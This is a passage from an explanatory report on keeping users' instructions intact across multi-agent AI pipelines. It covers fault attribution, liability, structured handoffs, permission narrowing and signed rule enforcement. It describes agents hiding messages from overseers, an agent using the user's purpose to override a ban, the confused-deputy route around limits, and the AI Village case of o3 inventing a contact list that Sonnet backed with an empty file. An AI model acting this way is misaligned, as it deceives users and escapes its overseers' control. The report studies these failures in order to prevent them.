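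responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this one made a difference. Each of the two messages that told the sender to go ahead gets ½, because the other would have to change first. The four steps in the original example each get 1, because correcting any of them would have been enough. The numbers don't have to add up to one, so a court couldn't use them directly to divide damages.

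Du and Chen tried this on a pipeline for maths problems with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combines the solvers' answers, and a verifier. The agents ran mainly on Qwen2.5-72B. Du and Chen planted one fault at a time and expected few of the failures to have joint causes, but 138 of 145 did. Typically, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator, which was required to combine the answers in a set way, let it through.

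That result depends heavily on the aggregator's duty. When Du and Chen kept the events the same and changed only what the agents were supposed to do, the verdict on who was at fault changed in about 70 per cent of cases. An auditor who knows exactly what happened still can't assign fault without each agent's instructions, which are among the records most likely to be missing.

Language models also assign blame too readily. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, the model judges named one every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer. In other simulations, a worker was hurt because an agent had failed to order a machine to stop. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless that agent was on the list of suspects. Du and Chen's method made neither mistake, but they had built the accidents and the method around the same definition of responsibility.

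### Logs split between companies

A company that runs every agent in a pipeline can at least collect the records in one place. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules and none controls the whole, and from open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority.

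Suppose an outside writing service runs the planner and the writer in the network example. The company and the service could each honestly blame the other, because each sees only part of the exchange. The company can see its reviewer's request to send the summary out "after security approval" and the reply, "process as planned, including security review", but not which of the service's agents changed the wording. The service can see both of its agents' messages but not the user's original instruction, so it can't tell how much the reviewer had already softened that instruction.

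In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan describes a harder case, where a coordinator chooses other companies' agents as it works. The company that deployed the coordinator may not know which agents took part, and an auditor wouldn't know whose logs to ask for. Pooling the logs would create a privacy problem if messages between agents contain as many private details as they did in AgentLeak, because every company involved would receive those details.

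### Handoffs that nobody can read

The agents discussed so far pass text to each other. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and software could in principle pass these numbers directly to another model. Builders have a reason to want this, because a short written message leaves out much of what was in the sender's context window.

If a log stored the numbers, an auditor with the same models might still find a cause by changing those numbers and rerunning the next agent to see whether the outcome changed. But nobody could read the handoff to check whether the sender's instructions still included the ban on sending. Any permission passed on in this form would be equally hard to verify.

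Text can also become unreadable. Reid and colleagues are concerned that agents' communication may drift beyond what people can follow, and that agents may coordinate through hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Du and Chen add that agents can influence one another outside the recorded channel, for instance by changing a shared environment, and an auditor who relies on the record won't see it. Who&When and the tests that followed it use logs that a judge can read, so we can learn little about these cases from their scores.

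### Who is liable?

Srinivasan argues that the law on AI liability assumes a single agent. Under that assumption, a developer builds a system, a deployer puts it into use, a user directs it, and one or more of them pay for any harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, follows this pattern. It prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Srinivasan, the statute doesn't settle which company is liable when agents from three companies cause harm through their interaction. Older legal doctrines also have trouble with such cases.

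| Doctrine | What it relies on | Srinivasan's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Component parts, in product liability | Fixed parts and a known assembler | The coordinator picks the parts while it is running |
| *Respondeat superior*, which makes a principal answer for an agent's acts | A principal who authorised those acts | No person chose this combination of agents |
| Joint tortfeasors, who share liability for one harm | Evidence of what each contributed | Most systems don't record the handoffs |

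The objection about evidence is the strongest, and research on attribution supports it. A plaintiff may have to show what each company's agent contributed, but in that research, evaluators with full logs and the correct answer found the decisive step less than a third of the time.

The objection about authorisation is easier to dispute. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) doesn't respond to Srinivasan, but it argues that what looks like a system's own decision traces back to objectives, permissions and a deployment that people chose. On that view, a company that lets its coordinator recruit other agents has authorised the recruiting, even if nobody approved the particular choice. Medsker and Virmani still see a gap in accountability, because no single party controls every link in the chain and the agents act faster than people can intervene.

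Both arguments are weaker when one company builds and runs the whole pipeline. An injured customer would then have an obvious party to sue, whichever agent made the mistake, and finding the faulty step would matter mainly for fixing the pipeline.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because a log is little help if nobody can connect an agent to its developer. Finally, legislators would set rules for dividing liability between companies. One option is to presume that the coordinator's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. The injured party would then not have to work out which step caused the harm, and the developer would have a good reason to keep records.

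Current law requires less. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events so that others can trace and audit what they did. Du and Chen describe this duty as already in force, but Medsker and Virmani report that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has delayed meaningful enforcement until 2027 or 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had taken effect and moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU has also withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive.

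Technical standards are further along. Srinivasan points to work on agent identity by NIST, the US standards agency, and to the OpenTelemetry project's conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, but says that no law yet requires the use of such tools. The pipeline in the network example would probably not count as high-risk in the EU, in which case the AI Act's logging duty would not require the company to record what its agents told one another, even after 2028.

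## What helps the original instructions survive to the last agent?

Better records would help the auditor explain why the summary went out, but the user's instruction was not to send it yet. To keep that instruction in force until the last agent acts, a builder can change what the agents write to one another, let later agents see the original request, limit the authority that each agent passes on, or give the whole job to one agent. Every option has a drawback, usually more tokens, more time or less flexibility.

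### A form instead of a paragraph

In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which the sending agent fills in a form with fixed fields. In their invented example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. If the chatbot writes the request as free text, it is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for those details are visibly empty, so the booking agent stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor.

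In the network example, the writer told the sender: "The vendor summary is finished and attached. Due Friday. Process as planned, including security review." As a form, the same handoff might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The vendor has the attached summary by Friday. |
| Constraint | Do not send the summary outside the company. |
| Condition that lifts the constraint | Security must first approve this version. It has not done so yet. |
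| Authority | Only the security team can approve. Only the user can change this rule. |
| Fallback | Ask security for approval now. If there is no answer by noon on Friday, tell the user and do not send. |

The form includes all four parts of a blocker. When Sun and colleagues restored those parts, the forbidden actions stopped. The form also assigns one agent to ask for approval, a job nobody had before. However, it is about four times as long as the original message, and the user never mentioned a fallback, so the reviewer would have had to ask for one or propose one.

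The writer can fill in these fields only if the planner passed on their content. The form therefore has to start with the reviewer, and ordinary software should copy the constraint from each form to the next so that no model rewords it. Even then, the reviewer may misread the user, an agent may wrongly record that security has approved, or the sender may read the form and go ahead anyway. The form also doesn't prevent harm that no instruction forbids.

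A field can also mean different things to different companies. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. An outside writing service might mark the summary "approved" because its own editor had signed it off, and the sender would have no reason to doubt it.

Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical controls, but their evidence mostly documents the problem rather than testing this solution. They cite Cemri and colleagues' finding that roughly one in three failures came from poor coordination between agents, and a GitHub engineering post that attributes failures to "missing structure, not model capability". They also cite Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the errors. None of these sources compares structured handoffs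 with equally complete prose. In Zeng's relay, precise prose preserved facts at least as well as the structured formats did, so the benefit probably comes more from having to state the condition at all than from the format.

Some of the framework's other advice could make the original instructions less likely to survive. Reid and colleagues suggest adding a software layer that paraphrases messages between agents, because this can disrupt malicious instructions and hidden signals. But rewording is also how "nothing goes out until security has approved" became "the process includes a security review". A builder who wants both protections would have to exempt the constraint from paraphrasing, and then find another way to make sure nobody had tampered with it.

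### Letting later agents see the original

The simplest remedy in the network example is to attach the user's 23 words to every handoff. Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that copying the original task is often not enough. In real use, the user and the agent may exchange many messages, and the agent may look things up before it divides the work, so many details can affect what a subtask means. Yan therefore wants agents to share their full traces, not just individual messages.

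Full traces fill up the receiving agent's context window, which builders often split the work to avoid. They can also make a rule easier to miss. GPT-5-mini disclosed private details far more often after reading a whole conversation than after reading a handoff that stated the restriction plainly. For a single prohibition, passing on the user's exact sentence with a clear restatement is probably safer than passing on the whole trace or only a paraphrase.

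Sharing everything also conflicts with privacy. Section 3 of the network plan lists internal server addresses, and a full trace would give them to every later agent, including any run by an outside company. Reid and colleagues advise builders to give each agent only information it is authorised to pass on. In one arrangement they describe, agents work with placeholders, and separate software inserts the real values after checking that the recipient is allowed to receive them.

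Access to shared files helps only if agents can tell an original from something another agent made up. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, agents including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus were organising an event there. o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and when it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence. A copy of the user's request needs the same label, or a later agent can't distinguish it from another agent's version.

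### Authority that can only narrow

Losing a rule does less damage if the next agent has no power to break it. Under what Reid and colleagues call delegation scope attenuation, an agent can pass on only permissions that it already has, and should pass on only those that the next agent needs. If A₀ is the set of actions that the principal permits and Aₖ is the set that the kth agent may take, then

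A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ.

Each set of permissions contains the next, so the last agent cannot gain a permission that the principal never gave, however badly the agents word their messages. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a team of agents fixing a login fault. The patching agent may write only in the folder with the login code, and the debugging agent may run tests. The cleanup agent may delete only temporary files, so it can't delete a test even if somebody tells it to "clean up irrelevant files".

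An agent may get round its own limits by asking an agent with more authority to act for it. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy, because it assumes the request is authorised. Narrowing permissions doesn't prevent this, since the second agent stays within its own. Reid and colleagues therefore want the principal's authority checked again at every sensitive action, not just at the start. If the principal withdraws a permission partway through a task, the change has to interrupt agents that are already working. Stopping a coordinator should also stop its subagents, and a time limit should shut down any that keep running.

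In the network example, narrowing the permission would not have preserved the blocker, because "may email the vendor" applies whether or not security has approved the summary. The condition has to be part of the permission, as in "may send this file to this vendor once security has approved it". Leaving the condition out of a message then doesn't remove it from the permission.

Narrowing permissions works better when a coordinator delegates to the other agents than when the agents work in a line. If permissions pass down the line, the reviewer needs authority to send email only so that it can give that authority to the sender. The company's own software could instead give the sender permission directly. Either way, someone has to predict what each agent will need, and an agent with too little authority will stop and wait.

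### Rules as signed records

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published a proposal called Constraint State Governance, which combines narrowing with storing the rules in software outside the agents, so the rules stay in force even if every agent loses them.

The first step is to turn each rule into a record with an identifier, a test that a program can run, the rule's scope, its priority over other rules, an expiry time and a version number. The record also includes a hash of the original wording, a short string computed from the text, so any change to the wording changes the hash. The governance software signs the record cryptographically, so only that software can produce a valid replacement.

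The software also tracks which rules are active, what each agent may do, how much of any budget remains, which material is sensitive and which permissions somebody has withdrawn. It computes a hash of this state and gives the agents a signed copy.

Before taking a critical action, such as emailing an outsider or deleting a file, an agent submits a proposal with its copy of the hash, its permission and any supporting evidence. The software works out what the action would read, change, delete or disclose. It then checks that the agent's hash is current, its permission covers the action, sensitive material would go only to permitted recipients or locations, the action passes the test for every active rule, and the evidence is good enough. If any check fails, the software blocks the action.

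Finally, the software logs the decision and the reason, including for blocked actions. It links the entries by updating a running hash,

r₍t+1₎ = H(r₍t₎ ∥ H(e₍t₎)),

where e₍t₎ is the new log entry, r₍t₎ is the running hash so far, H is the hash function and ∥ joins two pieces of data. Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so an auditor with a trusted copy of the latest one could detect the change.

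In the network example, the test might block any email that sends the summary outside the company unless the security team has signed an approval of that exact file. The software would then block the email on Thursday afternoon and log the missing approval, however the sender interpreted "process as planned".

### What the guarantee depends on

Li and colleagues prove that every critical action that takes place has passed all of these checks against the rules in force at the time, and that the log records why the software allowed it. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two different pieces of data with the same hash, that every critical action goes through the check, and that the test for each rule never passes an action that breaks it.

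The two cryptographic assumptions are standard. The third depends on the builder, and it fails if the sender can also reach the mail server through a script that the governance software doesn't control. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because someone has to turn an ordinary sentence into a program. A test that looks for an attached file will miss a summary pasted into the body of the email. The software will also reliably enforce the wrong rule if the person or model writing the test misreads the user as saying that security must review the network plan.

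Under Constraint State Governance, the system can therefore still misread the user, but mainly in the first translation, which the user could check before the work begins. In an ordinary pipeline, any agent can misstate the rule.

Li and colleagues accept that some instructions, such as "be careful with this data", will never become exact tests. They would leave these to written policy or human review, and have the software escalate any action whose effects it can't determine.

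### The replay on AgentLeak

The evidence so far covers a small part of the proposal. Li and colleagues applied a reduced version, CSG Lite, to the recorded AgentLeak runs. It removed forbidden details from the final output, shared memory and the messages between agents. Leaks in messages fell from 68.8 to 3.3 per cent of runs, and leaks in shared memory from 46.7 to 2.7 per cent. The share of runs with a leak anywhere fell from 68.9 to 5.7 per cent.

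This was a replay, so the agents never had to continue their work with the details missing. When El Yagoubi and colleagues masked details while agents were working, task success fell by nearly five points. Each AgentLeak task also comes with a list of its private details, which meant that turning a rule into a test took much less work. The replay did not test delegated authority, outdated rules or agents under pressure to finish, and it included nothing like the security team's approval.

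Li and colleagues then compared several filtering policies on the same records. The strictest exposed no forbidden details but also removed every permitted detail from the final outputs, so strict enforcement can make a pipeline useless. The best policies kept every permitted detail and exposed a forbidden one in only 1.7 per cent of runs.

They also propose training agents on such records. The training would compare only runs that followed the rules, so an agent couldn't earn a better score by deleting a failing test. They have not yet trained agents this way.

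### Rules that outlast their purpose

A system that preserves rules well will also preserve rules that the principal no longer wants. Suppose the security team is away on Thursday, and the user tells the planner that the head of IT can approve the summary instead. In an ordinary pipeline, the planner might pass this on. Under Constraint State Governance, someone with the right authority has to issue a new version of the rule, and the sender stays blocked until then. The delay is partly intentional, because otherwise any agent could report that the user had changed the rule, but it also holds up genuine changes.

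Expiry times carry the opposite risk, that a rule can lapse while it is still needed. If the builder sets all the rules for a job to expire at its Friday deadline, the ban on sending lapses then whether or not security has approved. For a blocker like this, it would be safer for only the permission to send to expire.

Rules can also conflict. An audit may require a company to keep information that a privacy rule requires it to delete. Li and colleagues argue that the system should at least show which rule prevailed, instead of letting an agent make the trade-off unseen. They don't claim to resolve such conflicts, which still need priorities and human judgement.

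Checking takes time as well. In Li and colleagues' design, each agent carries a hash that covers the log, so every new log entry makes all the agents' copies outdated. Agents working in parallel would have to fetch a new copy before almost every critical action. Li and colleagues limit the delay by applying the full checks only to actions that could do serious harm, such as deleting files, delegating work or disclosing information to outsiders.

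Reid and colleagues warn that human checks can fail because people who face a constant stream of requests start to approve them by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors among the requests to see whether the reviewer catches them.

### Keeping the work with one agent

These measures all protect an instruction as it passes between agents, but Yan argues in a 2025 article for not passing it between agents at all. In the article's main example, a coordinator has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine the two. Giving both subagents the full history prevents some misunderstandings, but they may still choose different visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit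 decisions", and decisions made separately can conflict.

Yan concluded that builders should by default use one agent that works through the task in order. For very long jobs, Yan suggested having a second model compress the history into its key details and decisions, but said this is hard to get right. Compressing the history is a form of compaction, so it can also lose the user's rule.

Anthropic described its multi-agent Research system the day after Yan's article appeared. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, replied that both articles address the same problem of how to give each agent the right context. The articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Subagents that search the web mostly read, so they rarely interfere with each other's work, whereas Yan's subagents were both writing parts of one product.

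Builders of multi-agent systems have since moved some way towards Yan's view. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then found that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. Multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks, and often took longer despite working in parallel. Anthropic still recommends them where separate context windows, parallel searches or specialised tools clearly help.

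Anthropic also advises builders to divide work by the context each part needs rather than by type of work. Planning, building and testing one feature require much the same information, so one agent should usually do all three. In one experiment with separate planning, building, testing and reviewing agents, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The network pipeline has the same flaw because it uses separate agents to read, plan and write a one-page summary. In October 2026, Anthropic published further advice on merging subagents back into the main agent, which it says can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

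Yan (2026) has also changed position, reporting in *Multi-Agents* that teams of agents now work in practice at Cognition, mostly when several contribute ideas but only one makes changes. A separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes proposed by Devin, the company's coding agent, and about 58 per cent of them are severe. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells. The reviewer works best without the coding agent's history, which seems to contradict Yan's earlier advice to share everything. But the coding agent still has the user's instructions and uses them to decide which findings to act on, so it matters less if the reviewer misses what the user wanted.

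Cognition also has manager agents that divide larger jobs among other agents. Yan says these managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about unfamiliar code and wrongly assumed that the other agents could see what they saw. The agents under them didn't report discoveries that other agents needed. Fixing each problem has taken special work, which Cognition is still doing.

Large teams of agents have done best where a program can check the result. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, could build the core of the Linux operating system. By contrast, Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a web browser built by a swarm of agents at the software company Cursor proved the concept but "fell far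 short of polished software". Yan points out that impressive demonstrations usually have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

The clearest success came from mathematics. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes the platform on which Claude produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November, Anthropic described how 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. The original platform divided the proof into exact mathematical statements and linked them with computer-checked proofs, so agents could work on separate parts. An agent that weakened a statement would have proved the wrong theorem, and the checker would not have accepted it in place of the right one. Few office instructions can be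 checked this completely by a computer.

A single agent would suit most of the network job, since the plan and a one-page summary fit in one context window. But keeping the email account separate is safer, because documents from outside can contain hidden instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent reading untrusted material have no power to act on it. One agent could therefore read the plan and write the summary, while a second holds the email account, receives the user's original message and can send only what security has approved. That would leave one handoff between agents instead of three.

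## What does alignment mean when no single agent holds the whole intention?

Even if every agent receives the user's exact words, it can still be unclear what each agent should do with them. People who call a pipeline aligned could mean that each agent follows the instructions it receives, that each agent serves the original principal's purpose, or that the principal would endorse the result. All three are usually true when a job goes well, but when it goes badly, some can be true while others are false, and judging the pipeline by any one of them sometimes gives the wrong answer.

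### Following the instructions at hand

Defining alignment as following instructions makes it easy to test. A tester can compare an agent's output with the message it received and ignore the rest of the pipeline.

But every agent can pass this test while the pipeline does what the user forbade. In the network example, suppose the builder told the reviewer to find the parts of the plan that a vendor needs, the planner to turn those notes into a brief, and the writer to carry out the brief and hand over the result. None of these instructions requires an agent to pass on the user's ban. If the writer then tells the sender to email the summary by Friday and the sender does so, all four agents have followed their instructions.

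Developers ask for more than this even from an agent working alone. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should consider a person's final goals as well as the immediate request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. A coder with that habit might have objected to the news recommender's ranking formula if it had seen enough of the program to know what the ranking was for.

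### Serving the original purpose

Requiring every agent to serve the original purpose would make the ban everybody's concern, but an agent can also use the purpose as a reason to ignore the ban. Suppose it is Friday afternoon and the security team hasn't replied. The sender knows that the user wants the vendor to have the summary today, and it reasons that the approval exists to stop internal server addresses from leaking. It searches the summary, finds no addresses and sends it. That is a sensible reading of the user's purpose, but the security team might have been looking for something else, and the user left the decision to the team.

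The sender is also badly placed to make this judgement. It comes last in the chain, so it has the least evidence of what the user wanted, yet it has the most power to act because it controls the email account.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, addresses this danger by confining an agent to a scope it shares with its user. The scope covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. The agent may not exceed this scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. For example, it can advise a user who is having trouble with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

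Strict scopes also have a drawback. In Srinivasan and colleagues' software teams, coders who kept to their own modules left dangerous programs unrepaired. A compromise is to let the original purpose restrict what an agent does but never extend it. The sender could then hold back an email that it suspects would defeat the user's purpose, but couldn't send one just because it suspects that doing so would serve that purpose. A coder who noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases could stop and report it, but couldn't rewrite another coder's module.

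Reporting alone didn't reliably help those teams, but the manager had authorized their safety lead at the start to edit any file. A builder who expects problems that cross the boundaries between agents can likewise write wider authority into one agent's scope.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes training Claude to pause in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions, while trying to keep it from stopping at every possible question. In a chain of agents, pausing to ask helps only if the question can reach the user. If the sending agent can reach only the writing agent, it would be asking an agent that never saw the user's message either.

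### Whose messages count as instructions

An agent late in a chain gets most of its text from other agents, so it matters how much authority the developer's rules give to such text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. When Claude coordinates subagents that also run on Claude, it acts as their operator or user, so they should give its instructions the weight they would give a person in that role. The coordinator should treat whatever the subagents return as information, even if worded as an order. Claude also doesn't have to obey agents that aren't its principals, such as one negotiating on behalf of somebody else.

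These rules suit a coordinator with subagents better than a chain of agents. Under the constitution, a party's role in the conversation determines whether it counts as an operator or a user, so the status of the writer's message seems to depend on how the builder connected the agents. The sender should treat the writer roughly as its user if the software delivers the message where a user's request would normally go, but should treat the same words only as information if they arrive in a file. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on systems with several models. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticizes the constitution for hardly considering communication between agents.

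The 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. An agent that delegates work must make sure its subagents, and their subagents, keep to the same scope and respect later changes, including orders to stop. If the delegating agent passes on an incomplete scope, the subagent may have no way of noticing.

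OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also reports an updated chain of command and a subsection on using conversations and memories to work out what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the two versions and found them philosophically and practically similar. The basic ranking has therefore probably survived, though details may differ.

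An agent can use rankings like these to decide whom to obey, but not to check whether a message reports the principal's wishes correctly. So the sender could obey the right party and still break the user's ban.

They also complicate the remedy of attaching the user's original words to every handoff. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a ban quoted in the writer's message would have no authority by default, while the writer's own request to send the summary might have a user's authority. A cautious agent should still wait before sending it, because the Spec also calls for confirmation before an action with serious consequences when the source of an instruction is unclear. To avoid relying on that caution, a builder could have the software put the user's words in each agent's standing instructions, or the developer could state there that any constraint quoted from the user is binding.

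Under Claude's constitution, Claude should be more wary of an unverified message that loosens its limits than of one that tightens them. The sender therefore needs to check a handoff claiming that security has approved the summary, but can act at once on one claiming that security hasn't. This rule suits blockers particularly well because a false delay usually does much less harm than a false approval.

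### What the principal would endorse

Judging a pipeline by whether its principal would endorse the result avoids a difficulty with the other two definitions, because no agent has to know the whole intention. This test also catches harm that no agent meant to cause. But one good result is weak evidence that a pipeline is aligned. Suppose the sender emails the summary on Thursday and security approves the same text unchanged on Friday. The user may be content, even though the pipeline would also have sent a summary full of server addresses. The test therefore has to cover the range of jobs the pipeline might get and how it does them.

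Principals can also endorse results that they shouldn't. A client who reads a polished report built on a false cost figure will probably approve it. Asking what the client would endorse if fully informed solves this, but then somebody else has to decide what that would be. Other people may also have reason to object to a result the client likes. The bank in Shen and colleagues' consultancy tasks, for example, might have welcomed a plan to sell refinancing to poorer households. For this reason, the definition used in this report also includes the limits set by the model's developer.

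A deeper objection is that the user may not have made up their mind. Suppose the user's instruction is "Nothing goes out until security has approved the summary." Security is running late, and the sender considers telling the vendor that the summary will arrive on Monday. Read literally, the instruction forbids that message, but the user was presumably thinking only of the summary. The user may also never have considered whether the vendor can have half the summary on Friday and the rest later. If the user would accept whichever answer somebody proposed first, there was no earlier intention for the agents to preserve, because the user forms it only when asked.

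Anthropic accepts that only the user can fill some gaps in a request, because they depend on the user's preferences or intent. If no agent in the chain asks the user, whichever agent happens to write the relevant sentence of a summary or instruction fills the gap instead.

Endorsement therefore works best as a test of the whole pipeline, applied over many jobs by someone who knows the facts. It gives little guidance to an agent in the middle, which never sees the result. That agent can follow its instructions, and stop or ask when they seem to conflict with what it knows of the original purpose.

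### Is a single agent a fair standard?

Researchers can't ask an imaginary client what it would endorse, so they often compare the team with a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues ran two versions of the single agent, and the second was told, in two added sentences, that it was responsible for the system's safety. Without the second version, they couldn't have told whether a team that did better after a safety prompt had improved only because the prompt mentioned safety.

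Comparing the pipeline with a single agent is a fair way to measure the effect of dividing the work, since the model and the task stay the same, but it is a weaker standard of alignment. In the sepsis task, no program could meet both goals, so the single agent's compromise between them was the model's own choice. A hospital that learned of the conflict might have raised the budget, accepted more missed cases or cancelled the program, and we can't tell from the experiment which it would have chosen.

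A single agent can also do badly. In the clinic that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, a coordinator running on Claude Sonnet 5 handled every caller itself. When the details of a case arrived over several calls, it succeeded with only 59.6 per cent of urgent patients, so a team that matched it would still fail about two in five. Success included rebooking the patient it had displaced.

Teams can also do better than the standard. In the clinic, extra instructions raised the score of Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent across all scenarios, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues tested these instructions only on the teams, so the coordinator might have improved with them too.

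### Three agents and two questions

The single-agent standard also doesn't specify what a team's view is when its members disagree. Suppose three agents check an email before it leaves the company. The rule is to send it only if the attached document is safe to share and the recipient is authorised to have it.

| | Is the document safe? | Is the recipient authorised? | Should it go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
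| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent has applied the rule correctly to its own judgements. If the handoff to the sender contains the majority's verdicts on the two questions, the sender finds that the document is safe and the recipient authorised, so it sends the email. If the handoff contains the agents' conclusions instead, the sender finds two votes to one against sending and does nothing. The agents and their judgements are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which of the two the builder chose to pass on.

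Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it is central to Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*. In 2002, List and Pettit had proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always give a group a complete and consistent set of answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of judgements from the members, counts the members equally and treats all the questions alike.

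Neither handoff is better in every situation. Suppose each agent answers each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and all their answers are independent. A majority of the three is then right about a single question with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

which is better than any one agent. (In *Q&A*, an October 2026 interview by Franklin and Rachman, List gives a real example, in which the most common answers from a class of students did much better in multiple-choice exams than the average student.) The next table compares what happens when the document is safe, first with an authorised recipient and then with an unauthorised one.

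| What the sender goes by | Sends to an authorised recipient | Sends to an unauthorised recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict on each question | 80% | 9% |
| Majority of the conclusions | 70% | 7% |
| Conclusions, which must be unanimous | 26% | 0.4% |

Passing on the verdicts gets more legitimate emails sent, but also more forbidden ones. Agents that share a model would gain less from voting than these figures suggest, because their errors aren't independent. Voting may be the wrong procedure for a blocker. The sender can look up whether the security team has approved the summary, and three agents' opinions don't change that.

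### Does the pipeline have an intention of its own?

When the sender follows the majority verdicts, the pipeline sends an email that two of its three checking agents would have held back. One might say that the pipeline itself wanted to send it, and List and Pettit take a version of this idea seriously. A group that needs consistent views must sometimes accept a conclusion that most of its members reject, so counting the members' views on a question is not enough to determine the group's view. In their account, a suitably organised group, such as a company, can have beliefs and goals of its own, even though these depend on what its members think and do.

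In the interview, List says that an agent must have a representation of its environment, have goals, and be able to act on the environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public square is not an agent, even if it moves in patterns that nobody planned.

Three checkers whose votes are tallied hardly qualify either. They make one decision and cannot detect a mistake in it or try another way to reach a goal. A coordinator that keeps a plan, sends out subagents, reads their reports and revises the plan comes much closer. A builder can often use such a system's goal to predict its next step, without following every message.

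A sceptic can accept all of this and still regard the group's intention as a figure of speech, a reaction that List acknowledges in the interview. In the email example, the agents' answers and the builder's counting rule fully explain the outcome. If the builder changes the rule, the supposed intention reverses, although no agent has changed its answer. In the coordinator's case, the plan may belong to one agent that uses the others as tools. The three conditions are also easy to meet, since even a thermostat arguably registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it.

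A defender could reply that companies also act through voting rules that somebody chose, yet we still find it useful to describe them as having goals. This justifies describing some pipelines by their goals, but it doesn't make those goals the principal's. The sceptical explanation is enough for the email example, and it is more useful to a builder because it identifies the part to change. For a long-running team that repairs its own plans, we may be able to predict more by assuming a shared goal than by listing separate instructions. In either case, asking each agent what it intends may not reveal what the pipeline will do.

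List is more concerned with responsibility. If nobody can trace a harm to any person's action, society has to either treat it like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find someone to answer for it. Companies can themselves be held liable because they have assets to pay with. List asks what the equivalent penalty for an AI system would be, and does not assume that the law on companies will also work for AI.

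### Aligned agents that don't cooperate

Even if every agent's goals exactly match its principal's, the result can be bad for all the principals. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood developed a theory of this in 2024 using what they call delegation games, in which several principals each send an agent to act for them.

In the paper's example, two groups of prehistoric people share their food. If both groups gather fruit, the outcome is worth 2 points. If only one group hunts a mammoth, the hunt fails and they have only the other group's fruit, worth 1 point. If both hunt, the outcome is worth 10 points. Suppose each group sends a robot with exactly the same preferences as the group. A robot that expects the other to gather fruit does best to gather fruit too, because hunting alone would lower the score from 2 to 1. Both robots can therefore keep gathering fruit forever and miss out on 8 points, even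 though each is perfectly aligned with its owner.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood call this shortfall welfare regret, meaning the best total welfare that the principals could have had minus the welfare they got. They prove a limit on it, which in simplified form is

the principals' regret ≤ failure to cooperate + misalignment + miscalibration.

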